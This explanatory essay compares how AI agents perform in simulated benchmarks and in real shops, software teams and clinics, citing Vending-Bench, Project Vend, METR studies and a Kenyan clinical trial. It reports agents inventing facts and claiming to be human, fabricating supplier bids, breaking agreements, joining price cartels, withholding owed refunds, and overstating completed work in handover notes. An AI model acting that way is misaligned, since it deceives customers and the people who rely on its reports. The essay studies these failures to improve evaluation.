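|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
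| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than the person on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. It believed an order had arrived when it hadn't, and its attempts to stock the machine failed. It then declared the business closed and wrote to the FBI to report the $2 daily fee as a crime. A person would probably have checked again later in the day. Other models went wrong in similar ways. Backlund and Petersson found only a weak correlation (0.17) between when an agent's memory filled up and when its sales stopped.

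### Customers who could bargain

The real shop, Project Vend, was a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and customers could message it on Slack. Part of the environment was still simulated. Andon Labs' staff played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and its email tool couldn't reach anyone else.

Anthropic reported that the shop lost money. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and the agent sold the cubes for less than it had paid. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes and some free goods. One customer pointed out that a 25% employee discount made little sense when nearly all the shop's customers were Anthropic employees. The agent then announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also passed up profitable sales, such as an offer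 of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online.

The agent also invented facts. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this episode.

According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), the company had seven machines in the offices of AI and related firms by August 2025. The machines had served more than 500 users and made more than $14,000 in sales, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

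One exchange in the report shows how the losses could grow. An agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet was selling everything for $1 in a promotion. A customer who saw nothing he wanted asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer, called Ben in the report, offered $1,000 for a thousand of these credits. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. Ben told it to do the maths correctly, and it agreed to give him $50,000 of credit. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. After $13 of other orders, Ben had $48,987 of credit left and had in effect paid nothing.

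The agent later asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders from the promotion, so it avoided much of the loss. Vending-Bench's simulated customers couldn't have caused that loss, because a formula determines what they buy and they can't ask for credit or dispute the agent's sums. The formula also limits the damage from a bad price. If the simulated agent charged $1 for everything, the machine would sell out and the agent would lose money only on that stock. In the office, customers could order things the shop didn't own (the same promotion offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1), so the agent could run up a debt of almost any size.

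### What changed in phase two

Anthropic's second report on the shop, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much better business. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. The agent had software for tracking customers and orders, a proper web browser, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before placing an order.

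According to Anthropic, one of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that required the agent to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Adding a separate agent for custom clothing and other branded goods also helped, perhaps because the first agent could then concentrate on food and drink.

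Adding an AI chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. The two agents sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many weaknesses. If a hospital has one agent check another's registrations, some mistakes will probably get past both.

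The agents remained easy to fool. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire the person who had reported it as a security guard, at less than California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee had become the business's real chief executive, based on votes that nobody had shown it.

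It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept adjusting the system and the improvements to models, tools and prompts overlapped. Its employees had also begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, which would have improved the results even if the agent had stayed the same. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal found new ways to get things for free when Anthropic let them try the shop. Futurism says that the newsroom's agent started with $1,000 and went broke on purchases that included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

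### Putting the lessons back into the simulation

Andon Labs used what it learned from the real machines to build Vending-Bench 2. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the new version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, but this figure is a calculation, whereas the $844 in the first version came from a person.

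Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, about 13% of that estimate. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model agreed to refund a simulated customer for an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay because every dollar mattered. In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

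The office agents had the opposite problem, in that they gave away too much. Newer models may simply bargain harder, but the instructions also differed. The competing agents' mission was to make more money than their rivals, while the office shop's instructions, according to Anthropic, were to make profits by stocking popular products. Simulated customers who never get a refund also can't complain to colleagues, as office customers can.

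A high balance can therefore be a bad sign. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse in the simulation than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. It still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and Andon Labs found none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour it had seen in other recent Claude models. A shop owner who chose an agent by its balance would have rejected the more honest one.

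Another way to improve the simulation is to base its customers on real sales. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) used six months of records from 99 vending machines to build a simulator in which one agent manages 20 of them. They tested its demand formula on eight weeks of held-out sales from 67 machines. The formula predicted total sales to within 0.7%, but its weekly errors for individual machines added up to 47% of sales. The equivalent figure was 56% for a forecast that repeated each machine's average over the previous four weeks.

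That check is useful, and the Vending-Bench paper doesn't report one for its own formula. But Shi and colleagues replayed the products that were actually on the shelves and did not test the effect of price changes. An agent changes prices all the time, so the simulator's predictions are least certain for the decisions the agent controls most. Four of the five agents they tested did worse than a fixed set of rules for managing stock.

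### A store and a café open to the public

In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to businesses with ordinary customers. It gave Luna, an agent running on a Claude model, $100,000 and a San Francisco store with two human employees. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders wanted to learn what the agent could and couldn't handle and use the findings to improve benchmarks.

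Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Good Morning America reported that early on, the store had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 of goods, while rent was around $7,500 a month. Backlund said the agent could do each part of the job but might lack something more strategic. Luna kept ordering too many candles and told callers it had ordered tea, which the store doesn't sell, according to Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026).

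In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had forgotten its own policy and needed a reminder (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). A reporter who visited in September found no customers (Slashdot, 2026, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*).

The Stockholm café was also still not making a profit in November 2026. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the takings. A possible reason appears in Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a second-hand Vietnamese account. The agent saw that pastries were going to waste in the summer and stopped ordering fresh food. Customers who came in for lunch then left, and some said they wouldn't return.

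The original Vending-Bench formula would leave out part of this loss. It reduces sales when the range of products is poor, but calculates each day separately, so a customer who leaves disappointed on Monday has no effect on Tuesday's sales. An agent could cut waste in the simulation without learning that doing so can also drive away regular customers.

In a talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) proposes turning such operating records from real cafés and stores into repeatable evaluations. These could show whether a new model would also cancel the pastries but, like other recordings, not how customers would respond if it kept them.

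### How much of the gap comes from the simulation

Almost everything else changed along with the move from simulation to a real shop, so the results do not establish that agents can run a shop in simulation but not in reality.

| | First Vending-Bench | Office shop, phase one | San Francisco store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Nine models, not including Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A Claude model |
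| Customers | A formula | Anthropic employees | The public |
| Suppliers | GPT-4o, using facts about real firms | Andon Labs' staff | Real businesses |
| Physical work | A second agent | Andon Labs' staff | Two employees |
| What it could sell | Whatever fitted in the machine | Almost anything a customer asked for | Whatever it chose to stock |

Some of these differences made the real agents look worse. Andon Labs says that people tried to fool its agents several times on most days at every site, and accepts that this made the tests somewhat less realistic. People in an ordinary office ask for discounts, but probably few would try to buy a MacBook for $5 by copying an employee's Slack profile, as some customers did with an Andon Labs employee's.

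Help from staff and friendly customers probably reduced the losses. A person had to approve each purchase, so nobody received a cheap MacBook. Staff and customers also kept the agents on track by reminding them that they needed to make a profit.

The store and café avoid the problem of customers who work at AI companies, but nobody has run them with a human manager for comparison. A café with fewer than ten sales a day would lose money under almost any manager, and its low sales may be due to the agent's decisions or to a bad location.

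The simulation did show agents turning a small setback into a crisis before Andon Labs reported the same behaviour in its real machines. When staff were slow to handle refunds there, the AI chief executive of one shop began writing about a "nuclear payment apocalypse", much as the simulated shopkeeper had written to the FBI.

To measure the effect of the simulation itself, researchers would have to run the same agent in both settings, with the same model, scaffold, instructions and starting cash. They could put machines in ordinary offices and build a simulated copy of each, with the same products, costs and opening hours. They would record the simulation's predicted profit, discounts and sales below cost before the machines opened.

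Half the real machines would let customers message the agent, and the other half would only let them buy. The simulation would have the same two versions, with simulated users sending the messages. If the predictions held for the machines without messaging but failed for those with it, the simulated conversations would be the likely cause. If they failed for both, the researchers would look first at the demand formula and the suppliers. They could also pay testers to push for discounts at a fixed rate in both settings and report those results separately.

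Staff would restock the machines but give no business advice. They would block illegal or ruinous purchases and record what each one would have cost. Human managers would run some of the machines through the same text interface, to show how much money a competent person could make at those sites. The researchers should test at least two agents, since a simulation that gets the profits wrong might still rank the agents correctly. The agents might recognise the simulation as a test, so the researchers would need to check for that separately.

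This would take more machines than Andon Labs had in 2025. Suppose, with invented numbers, that profits at different sites have a standard deviation of $800, and that the researchers repeat the simulation until they know its average almost exactly. They would need about 20 real machines for each agent and each version of the shop to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $500 ((2.8 × 800 ÷ 500)² ≈ 20). With only seven, the gap would have to be about $850 for them to have the same chance of detecting it.

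## Passing the test and producing work that others can use

A grader records success when an agent's output passes its checks. In a workplace, somebody also has to accept the output, and it has to fit local practice and should leave no hidden work for other people. An agent can pass the checks without meeting these requirements, even if the simulated patients are realistic and the agent never suspects it is being tested. For example, the people who played tau-bench's customers often disagreed with its program's verdict on whether the agent had finished the task.

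Suppose the hospital's agent registers 200 patients in a day, and 182 of them (91%) pass the vendor's checks. The agent records the reason for each visit in the patient's own words, but the triage nurses sort patients by a standard list of complaints. The agent also enters the insurer's name, while the billing office uses codes. The vendor's checks accept both the patient's wording and the insurer's name. The table gives an invented time budget for the day.

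| Work | Clerks register patients | Agent registers patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks register 200 patients, 6 minutes each | 20 hours | 0 |
| Clerks check the agent's entries, 1.5 minutes each | 0 | 5 hours |
| Clerks redo 18 failed registrations, 10 minutes each | 0 | 3 hours |
| Nurses rewrite the reason for the visit | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Billing staff correct insurance details | 2 hours | 12 hours |
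| Total | 23 hours | 26 hours |

A manager who looks only at the front desk sees 12 hours saved, but the hospital as a whole spends 3 more hours. If the IT staff gave the agent the billing office's codes and corrections fell to 4 hours, the total would drop to 18 hours, but the vendor's score would still be 91%.

Most of the evidence on this gap comes from software, where firms keep a record of each change and who reviewed it. A programmer usually proposes a change as a pull request, which colleagues examine before merging it into the shared code. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) lists what a commercial firm requires before release: peer review, automated tests, a security scan and approval. Coding benchmarks typically reproduce only the automated tests.

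### Agents in a simulated software firm

In *SWE-CoWork*, Xuan and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 101 assignments, each in a different real codebase, inside a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a short briefing. It has to consult colleagues and office records to find out what to build, settle contradictions, write the code, test it and leave a handover note. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that the requirements are spread over six colleagues on average, that the agent has eight hours, and that a typical reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files.

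| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes, which is a strict rule for work of this size. An agent that met each of ten independent requirements 90% of the time would complete about 35% of its assignments. A real team might also accept a change with a small fault and fix it the next day, so some of the 92% of assignments counted as incomplete may still have produced useful work.

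Not knowing what to build accounts for only part of the agents' problem. When the researchers supplied all the requirements at the start, GPT-6 Astra passed nearly 79% of the tests but still completed only eight assignments.

Claude Opus 5.5 failed to obtain some requirements from colleagues and failed to implement others that it had learned. It sent an average of 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Of the test failures that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% arose in the coding stage, after the agent had learned what was needed. In 49 runs, it stopped before finishing the assignment.

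Its handover notes listed 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. The recipient can't tell which 255 are wrong, so they have to check all 826. A score based on the code alone would miss this extra work.

As in the tests with simulated customers, a language model (GPT-5.6 Terra) played the colleagues, and Cornelißen notes that the researchers didn't compare it with real colleagues. GPT-6 Astra classified the agents' behaviour. The researchers call the links they found between behaviour and results exploratory.

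Other benchmarks also show low completion rates. *Take It From Here* (2026) had agents take over ongoing projects and found that they delivered everything required in 4.95% of cases on average. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, reached 10.81%, but that is four of 37 projects, only two more than the next best.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows how an agent can leave faults behind while each new piece of work looks fine. It gives agents chains of 20 requests in the same codebase. The models passed the last request's own tests in 84–94% of the chains that reached a final state, but 29–55% of those chains contained a failing test from an earlier request or from the original code. The agents tended to test what they had written instead of what the user had asked for. GPT-6 Astra ended 51.1% of its chains successfully, but only 36.1% without failing a request or breaking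 a working test along the way. Someone using the software in the meantime would have run into those faults.

Agents can score above single digits even under a stricter definition of good work. In *sudo L7* (2026), more than half of the criteria an agent must meet concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent warned of a risk or overstated what it had done. The strongest agents still pass about half their attempts.

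The same difference between average quality and complete work appears in other tasks. *EverydayBench* (2026) covers digital chores such as looking things up, comparing options and planning. A run passes only if it scores at least 85% overall and no part of the work falls below a minimum. Only 32.3% of 1,771 runs passed, even where average scores were high. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the average score in Stripe's test of payment integrations was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

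*Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, from the data company Snowflake, points the other way. It describes 65 changes that Snowflake's engineers had made to their own software. Given a description of each change, the best agent solved 62 of them at least once in three tries. This suggests that agents can do a lot of real programming once somebody has decided what to build. But the agent was Snowflake's own, and the 62 may include changes that passed the hidden tests but that Snowflake's reviewers would have sent back.

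### Asking the people who would have to accept the work

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 changes that AI had written for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project. Nearly all the changes had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers reviewed them much as they would any pull request, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

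Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader, compared with 35 points before it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

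Maintainers rejected many changes for poor code quality, but they rejected others because the change broke something else or failed to fix the original problem. METR also tried a more lenient standard that counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met that standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half of their scores from the automated grader.

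The comparison with human work is less fair than the 68% figure suggests, because the human changes had already been through review, whereas each model had one attempt and no feedback. METR says that better prompting could probably fix many of the faults, and it doesn't claim that the models are incapable of acceptable work. However, it told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier for the models to meet. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different now.

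Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests from a pull request may reject a valid solution because their author wrote them to check one particular change. METR looked for this by showing maintainers changes that had failed the automated tests, and found only one wrongly rejected solution in 27 cases.

METR (2025) found the same problem in an earlier, smaller study. On 18 real tasks from two large projects, agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use as it was, because it lacked tests, was badly formatted or was of poor quality.

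In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported testing agents on research, which has no suite of tests to pass. The agents did the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and people who have worked on a question for months may be harder to satisfy than an ordinary reviewer. But they are also best placed to notice when an experiment runs perfectly and answers the wrong question.

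### Measuring hours with a randomised trial

Whether a change is accepted doesn't show whether it saved time, because the programmer may have spent all day correcting it first, and a rejected change can still be quicker to fix than to write from scratch. To measure time saved, researchers have to compare the hours people spend with and without AI.

METR did this in a randomised trial in 2025. According to tianpan.co (2026), 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they maintained. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Developers therefore couldn't save AI for the easy tasks, so any average difference in time too big to be chance comes from being allowed to use it. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with controlled experiments on isolated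 tasks, in which AI made developers 21–56% faster.

The slowdown surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could complete 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The maintainers' result makes the slowdown a little less puzzling, because if half the changes that pass the tests need more work, a developer has to read all of them closely to find that half. But the trial covered experts working on code they knew well with the tools of early 2025, so it is poor evidence about newcomers or the tools of late 2026.

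In METR's follow-up, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. Suppose all of a developer's tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving, however carefully the researchers randomise. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task. In 2026, METR concluded that its data probably understated the benefit of AI and that it had to change the design.

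A hospital could have the same problem. If clerks can choose which arrivals go into a trial, they might leave out the straightforward patients so that the agent can handle them, and the trial would make the agent look less useful than it is.

### What happened inside one company

Field studies don't require anyone to give up AI, but they must estimate what would have happened without it. He and colleagues studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month before the announcement and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

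That ratio also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using it, then divided that by the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. For example, if a developer's output rises from 20 pull requests to 30 after they start using AI, while the comparison group's rises from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is a 25% increase ((30 ÷ 20) ÷ (24 ÷ 20) = 1.25).

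The researchers' preferred estimate is 1.46 times. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the increase came as they used it more. This later increase is less certain, because a productive few months may lead developers to use AI more. Two alternative methods, which compare each adopter only with people who had not yet adopted, gave smaller estimates that were not statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

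The approach assumes that adopters and their colleagues would have followed the same trend without AI. This assumption would fail if, for example, developers tended to adopt AI in the same month they decided to work harder. He et al. found flat trends before adoption, which support the assumption but can't rule out a change that starts in the month of adoption. They regard the data as strong evidence that AI raised output, but not of exactly how much.

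Developers don't seem to have split single pieces of work into several pull requests, even though an official target gave them an incentive to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The added changes weren't all routine either, since new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. These figures don't show whether the extra code was useful to customers.

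Other people bore much of the burden. Pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and the company coped mainly by automating reviews.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The extra work in the invented hospital takes up hours of the nurses' and billing staff's day, while some of the extra work in this company is checking that people stopped doing, which is harder to see. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality didn't suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues say this measure misses defects, outages and code that will be difficult to maintain.

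The drop in human review also makes merged pull requests a weaker sign of usable work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone else. The maintainers in METR's study read each change and rejected about half of those that had passed the tests. A project that merges changes without reading them would record the rejected changes as successes.

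The company was also an unusually good place for AI to succeed, with no limits on how much developers could use it. Even there, adoption raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. A hospital with a 20-year-old record system would probably see a result closer to the one for older codebases.

### From code to software that people use

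Turning merged pull requests into a product takes further work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used a matched event study, which compares how developers' work changes after they adopt a tool with how similar developers' work changes over the same period. Commits, the individual saved changes that make up a pull request, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

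Releases of finished software rose by only about 30%, according to *Code vs. ship*, the investor Robeco's summary of the paper. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but none in total use.

They attribute the difference to the people in the rest of the process, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without the other. To see what 0.25 implies, suppose that output depends equally on AI effort A and human effort H, each starting at 1:

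output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If AI effort rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even with unlimited AI effort, it would rise by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, so the closeness of these figures to the observed 30% means little, but the formula shows why a large gain in one step can lead to only a small gain in final output.

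This study covers far more people than the one inside a single company, but it has a similar weakness. Developers may adopt an agent because they are about to start a large project, and matching them with others who were equally active last month won't remove that difference. This weakness matters less for the contrast between commits and releases, because the same developers produced both, and an unusually ambitious group might be expected to release more software as well.

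### Whether the gap is temporary

Both the tools and people's skill with them were improving during the studies. In the company that He and colleagues studied, developers made 1.51 times as many pull requests three months after adopting AI and 1.99 times as many after nine. A trial that ended after a few weeks would have missed most of that increase. But newer models arrived in the same months, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from better models and how much from developers' practice.

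METR's study of maintainers gives only weak evidence on whether better models narrow the gap. The share of changes that maintainers accepted rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, which would mean the gap was widening. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could easily have been constant or narrowing.

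Output may also lag behind activity. A programmer who writes three times as much code in March may not release anything until autumn, and a new app needs time to find users. If delay is the main reason for the gap, releases by the earliest adopters should catch up with their commits over the next year or two. If the bottleneck is human effort, releases will stay behind until firms change how they choose, review and distribute what they build. The published averages fit both explanations.

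The company with the doubled target removed such a bottleneck by having people check less. The data can't show whether that was a real saving, because faults may take years to appear and the data end in April 2026, when AI had been writing most of the company's code for only a few months.

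## Evaluating agents inside real work

In the invented hospital budget, much of the burden created by the agent fell on triage nurses and billing staff who never used it. To find such effects, the hospital has to study the department while the agent works there. Situated evaluation is meant to do this. The idea came from research on photocopiers, classrooms and offices, long before language-model agents existed.

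### Photocopiers and classroom email

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, supplied much of the theory in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). Many designers at the time treated a plan as a program that a person carries out. Suchman compared it to a canoeist's plan for running rapids, which helps the canoeist start in a good position but can't determine each stroke in advance. She filmed people using a photocopier with a built-in help system. The system tracked their progress by matching the few actions it could detect, such as a button press, to a plan for making copies. It couldn't detect users puzzling over an instruction, so it sometimes continued as if nothing were wrong.

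Bertram Bruce, Andee Rubin and Junghyun An define situated evaluation in a chapter of Whitworth and de Moor's *Handbook of Research on Socio-Technical Design and Social Networking Systems* (2009). Situated evaluation studies an innovation as people use it, on the assumption that the same software becomes something different in each setting. The evaluator describes what the developers intended, examines the settings where people use the software, and then tries to explain why people in each setting use it as they do.

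Their example is Quill, a writing program that schools in the United States and Canada used from 1983 to 1987. It included Mailbag, an early form of email meant to give pupils real readers. One teacher in an Alaskan village let her pupils use Mailbag however they liked, and by spring they had mostly lost interest. Another teacher in the same village promised never to read his class's messages, and Mailbag stayed so popular that he had to ration it. Elsewhere, a teacher found that pupils were sending love letters and withdrew Mailbag at once. An average across the three classes would not describe what happened in any of them.

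Twidale, Randall and Bentley (1994), in *Situated Evaluation for Cooperative Systems*, applied the term "situated evaluation" to software that people use to work together. A later paper in that field, *Situating evaluation in scenarios of use* (2004), reports that its method was good at identifying the human and organisational factors behind a system's success, but less useful for measurable benefits, which had been one of its main goals. A hospital deciding whether to keep an agent needs to know about both, so it has to combine close observation with counts and a comparison group.

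### The argument for studying real use

The case for situated evaluation rests on two premises.

1. Work depends on repairs that people make on the spot and on agreements that nobody has written down.
2. A simulation contains only what its designer knew to include.
3. Therefore, some of what determines an agent's success will appear only in use.

Suppose the hospital's clerks type two asterisks after a patient's surname to warn the triage nurse that the patient seems confused, a practice no manual mentions. The agent removes the asterisks because names shouldn't contain them. The nurse then stops getting the warning, but the vendor's test counts the tidied name as correct.

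One objection to the first premise is that much work is routine and people can write down their unwritten agreements. For example, pupils in one class using Quill kept leaving their seats to check for messages, so they and their teacher made a poster with a pocket for each pupil, where a red slip meant that a message was waiting. Many other teachers then copied the idea. *From Workplace to Development* argues more broadly that studies of many workplaces, taken together, can help designers make decisions. The hospital could likewise ask its clerks about their habits and send the vendor a list. But people are bad at listing habits they no longer notice, so somebody would probably have to watch the clerks at the desk, which would already be a small study of real work.

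The second premise is too strong if the designer builds the simulation from records. Last month's records would contain the asterisks even if the vendor had never heard of them. But the records wouldn't explain what the asterisks meant, and a simulated nurse wouldn't notice if they were gone. The agent could therefore delete every asterisk without lowering its score.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because factors first discovered in use can often be simulated afterwards. Once the hospital has discovered the asterisks, for example, the vendor can add them to the simulation. The argument doesn't establish how much these factors matter, either. If clerks use the asterisks six times a year, the vendor's score may be nearly right. A field study is also limited, because it covers only what happened while it was running. A month without a computer failure provides no evidence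 of how the agent handles one.

### From watching clerks to monitoring the agent

The hospital can start the evaluation before it deploys the agent by having an observer sit with the clerks, time their work, and follow some of the records to triage and billing. This gives the hospital a baseline for the agent. Without that baseline, a manager who finds that the agent mixed up two records won't know whether the clerks do so more often.

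The next option is silent running, in which the agent receives real information but its output goes only to a log. The agent could listen to each conversation between a clerk and a patient and draft a record, which the hospital would compare with the clerk's. This shows how the agent handles the department's real mix of patients, and a wrong draft harms nobody. But as with a recording, the agent hears only the answers to the clerk's questions, so the hospital can't find out whether the agent's own questions would have confused patients.

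When a clerk supervises the agent and approves each entry, the hospital can see how patients respond to the agent and what the clerks correct. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes a broadly similar early-stage evaluation, in which two public health facilities in Kenya used a supervised tool in routine newborn care. The main danger is that clerks start approving entries without reading them. When nurses and billing staff find errors, the hospital can check for this by counting how many of them a clerk had approved.

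None of these designs shows what would have happened without the agent. To estimate that, the hospital could assign some shifts to use the agent and others to work as before, preferably at random. Assigning individual patients would be less informative because the same nurse would handle records with and without the agent, so time lost on the agent's records would delay the others too. A group of six hospitals could introduce the agent at one site a month, in random order. The sites still waiting would show whether something else, such as a flu outbreak, had slowed registration everywhere. Both designs estimate the average effect of making the agent available, including to staff who ignore it.

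Even a good trial is usually too small to detect rare harm, so monitoring has to continue afterwards. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of myocarditis (heart inflammation) after Covid vaccination. A database of reported side effects helped reveal the problem, which led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Such monitoring depends on someone noticing and reporting the harm, and it has no comparison group.

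### A clinical tool in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, has used most of these methods on a single tool, AI Consult. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it finds a problem. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice. AI Consult can't order a test or change a prescription, so it isn't an agent. The evidence on it is still useful because it shows that the same model can have different effects depending on how people use it.

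*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the decision support tool. For the others, it ran the tool silently and logged the alerts they would have seen.

Penda's staff had tested AI Consult extensively before release. But when they watched clinicians using it at work, they found that its advice often arrived too late to be useful, because the clinics were sending many requests at once and slowing it down. Penda's engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. A load test could have exposed the problem earlier.

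At first, showing the alerts to clinicians made little difference, as 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then had colleagues coach clinicians and sent each clinician their own figures, ranked against their peers'. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those whose alerts were silent.

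Independent doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, after the coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. Penda used GPT-4o throughout, so a benchmark of the model would have given the same score in both periods.

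Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which their first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, with little change in the other group. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* argues that evaluators should measure such changes in what people can do after using a system for some time, as well as the quality of its output.

These results warrant caution. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and employs some of the researchers. Pairs of doctors who rated the same record agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The measured reduction in treatment errors was 13% when doctors rated the records and 21.5% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this difference may be because the clinicians had been writing notes that a language model was checking.

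The patients' own reports didn't establish whether the tool helped them. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also hard to interpret. Those whose clinician had prescribed inappropriate medication were less likely to do so (7.9%, compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

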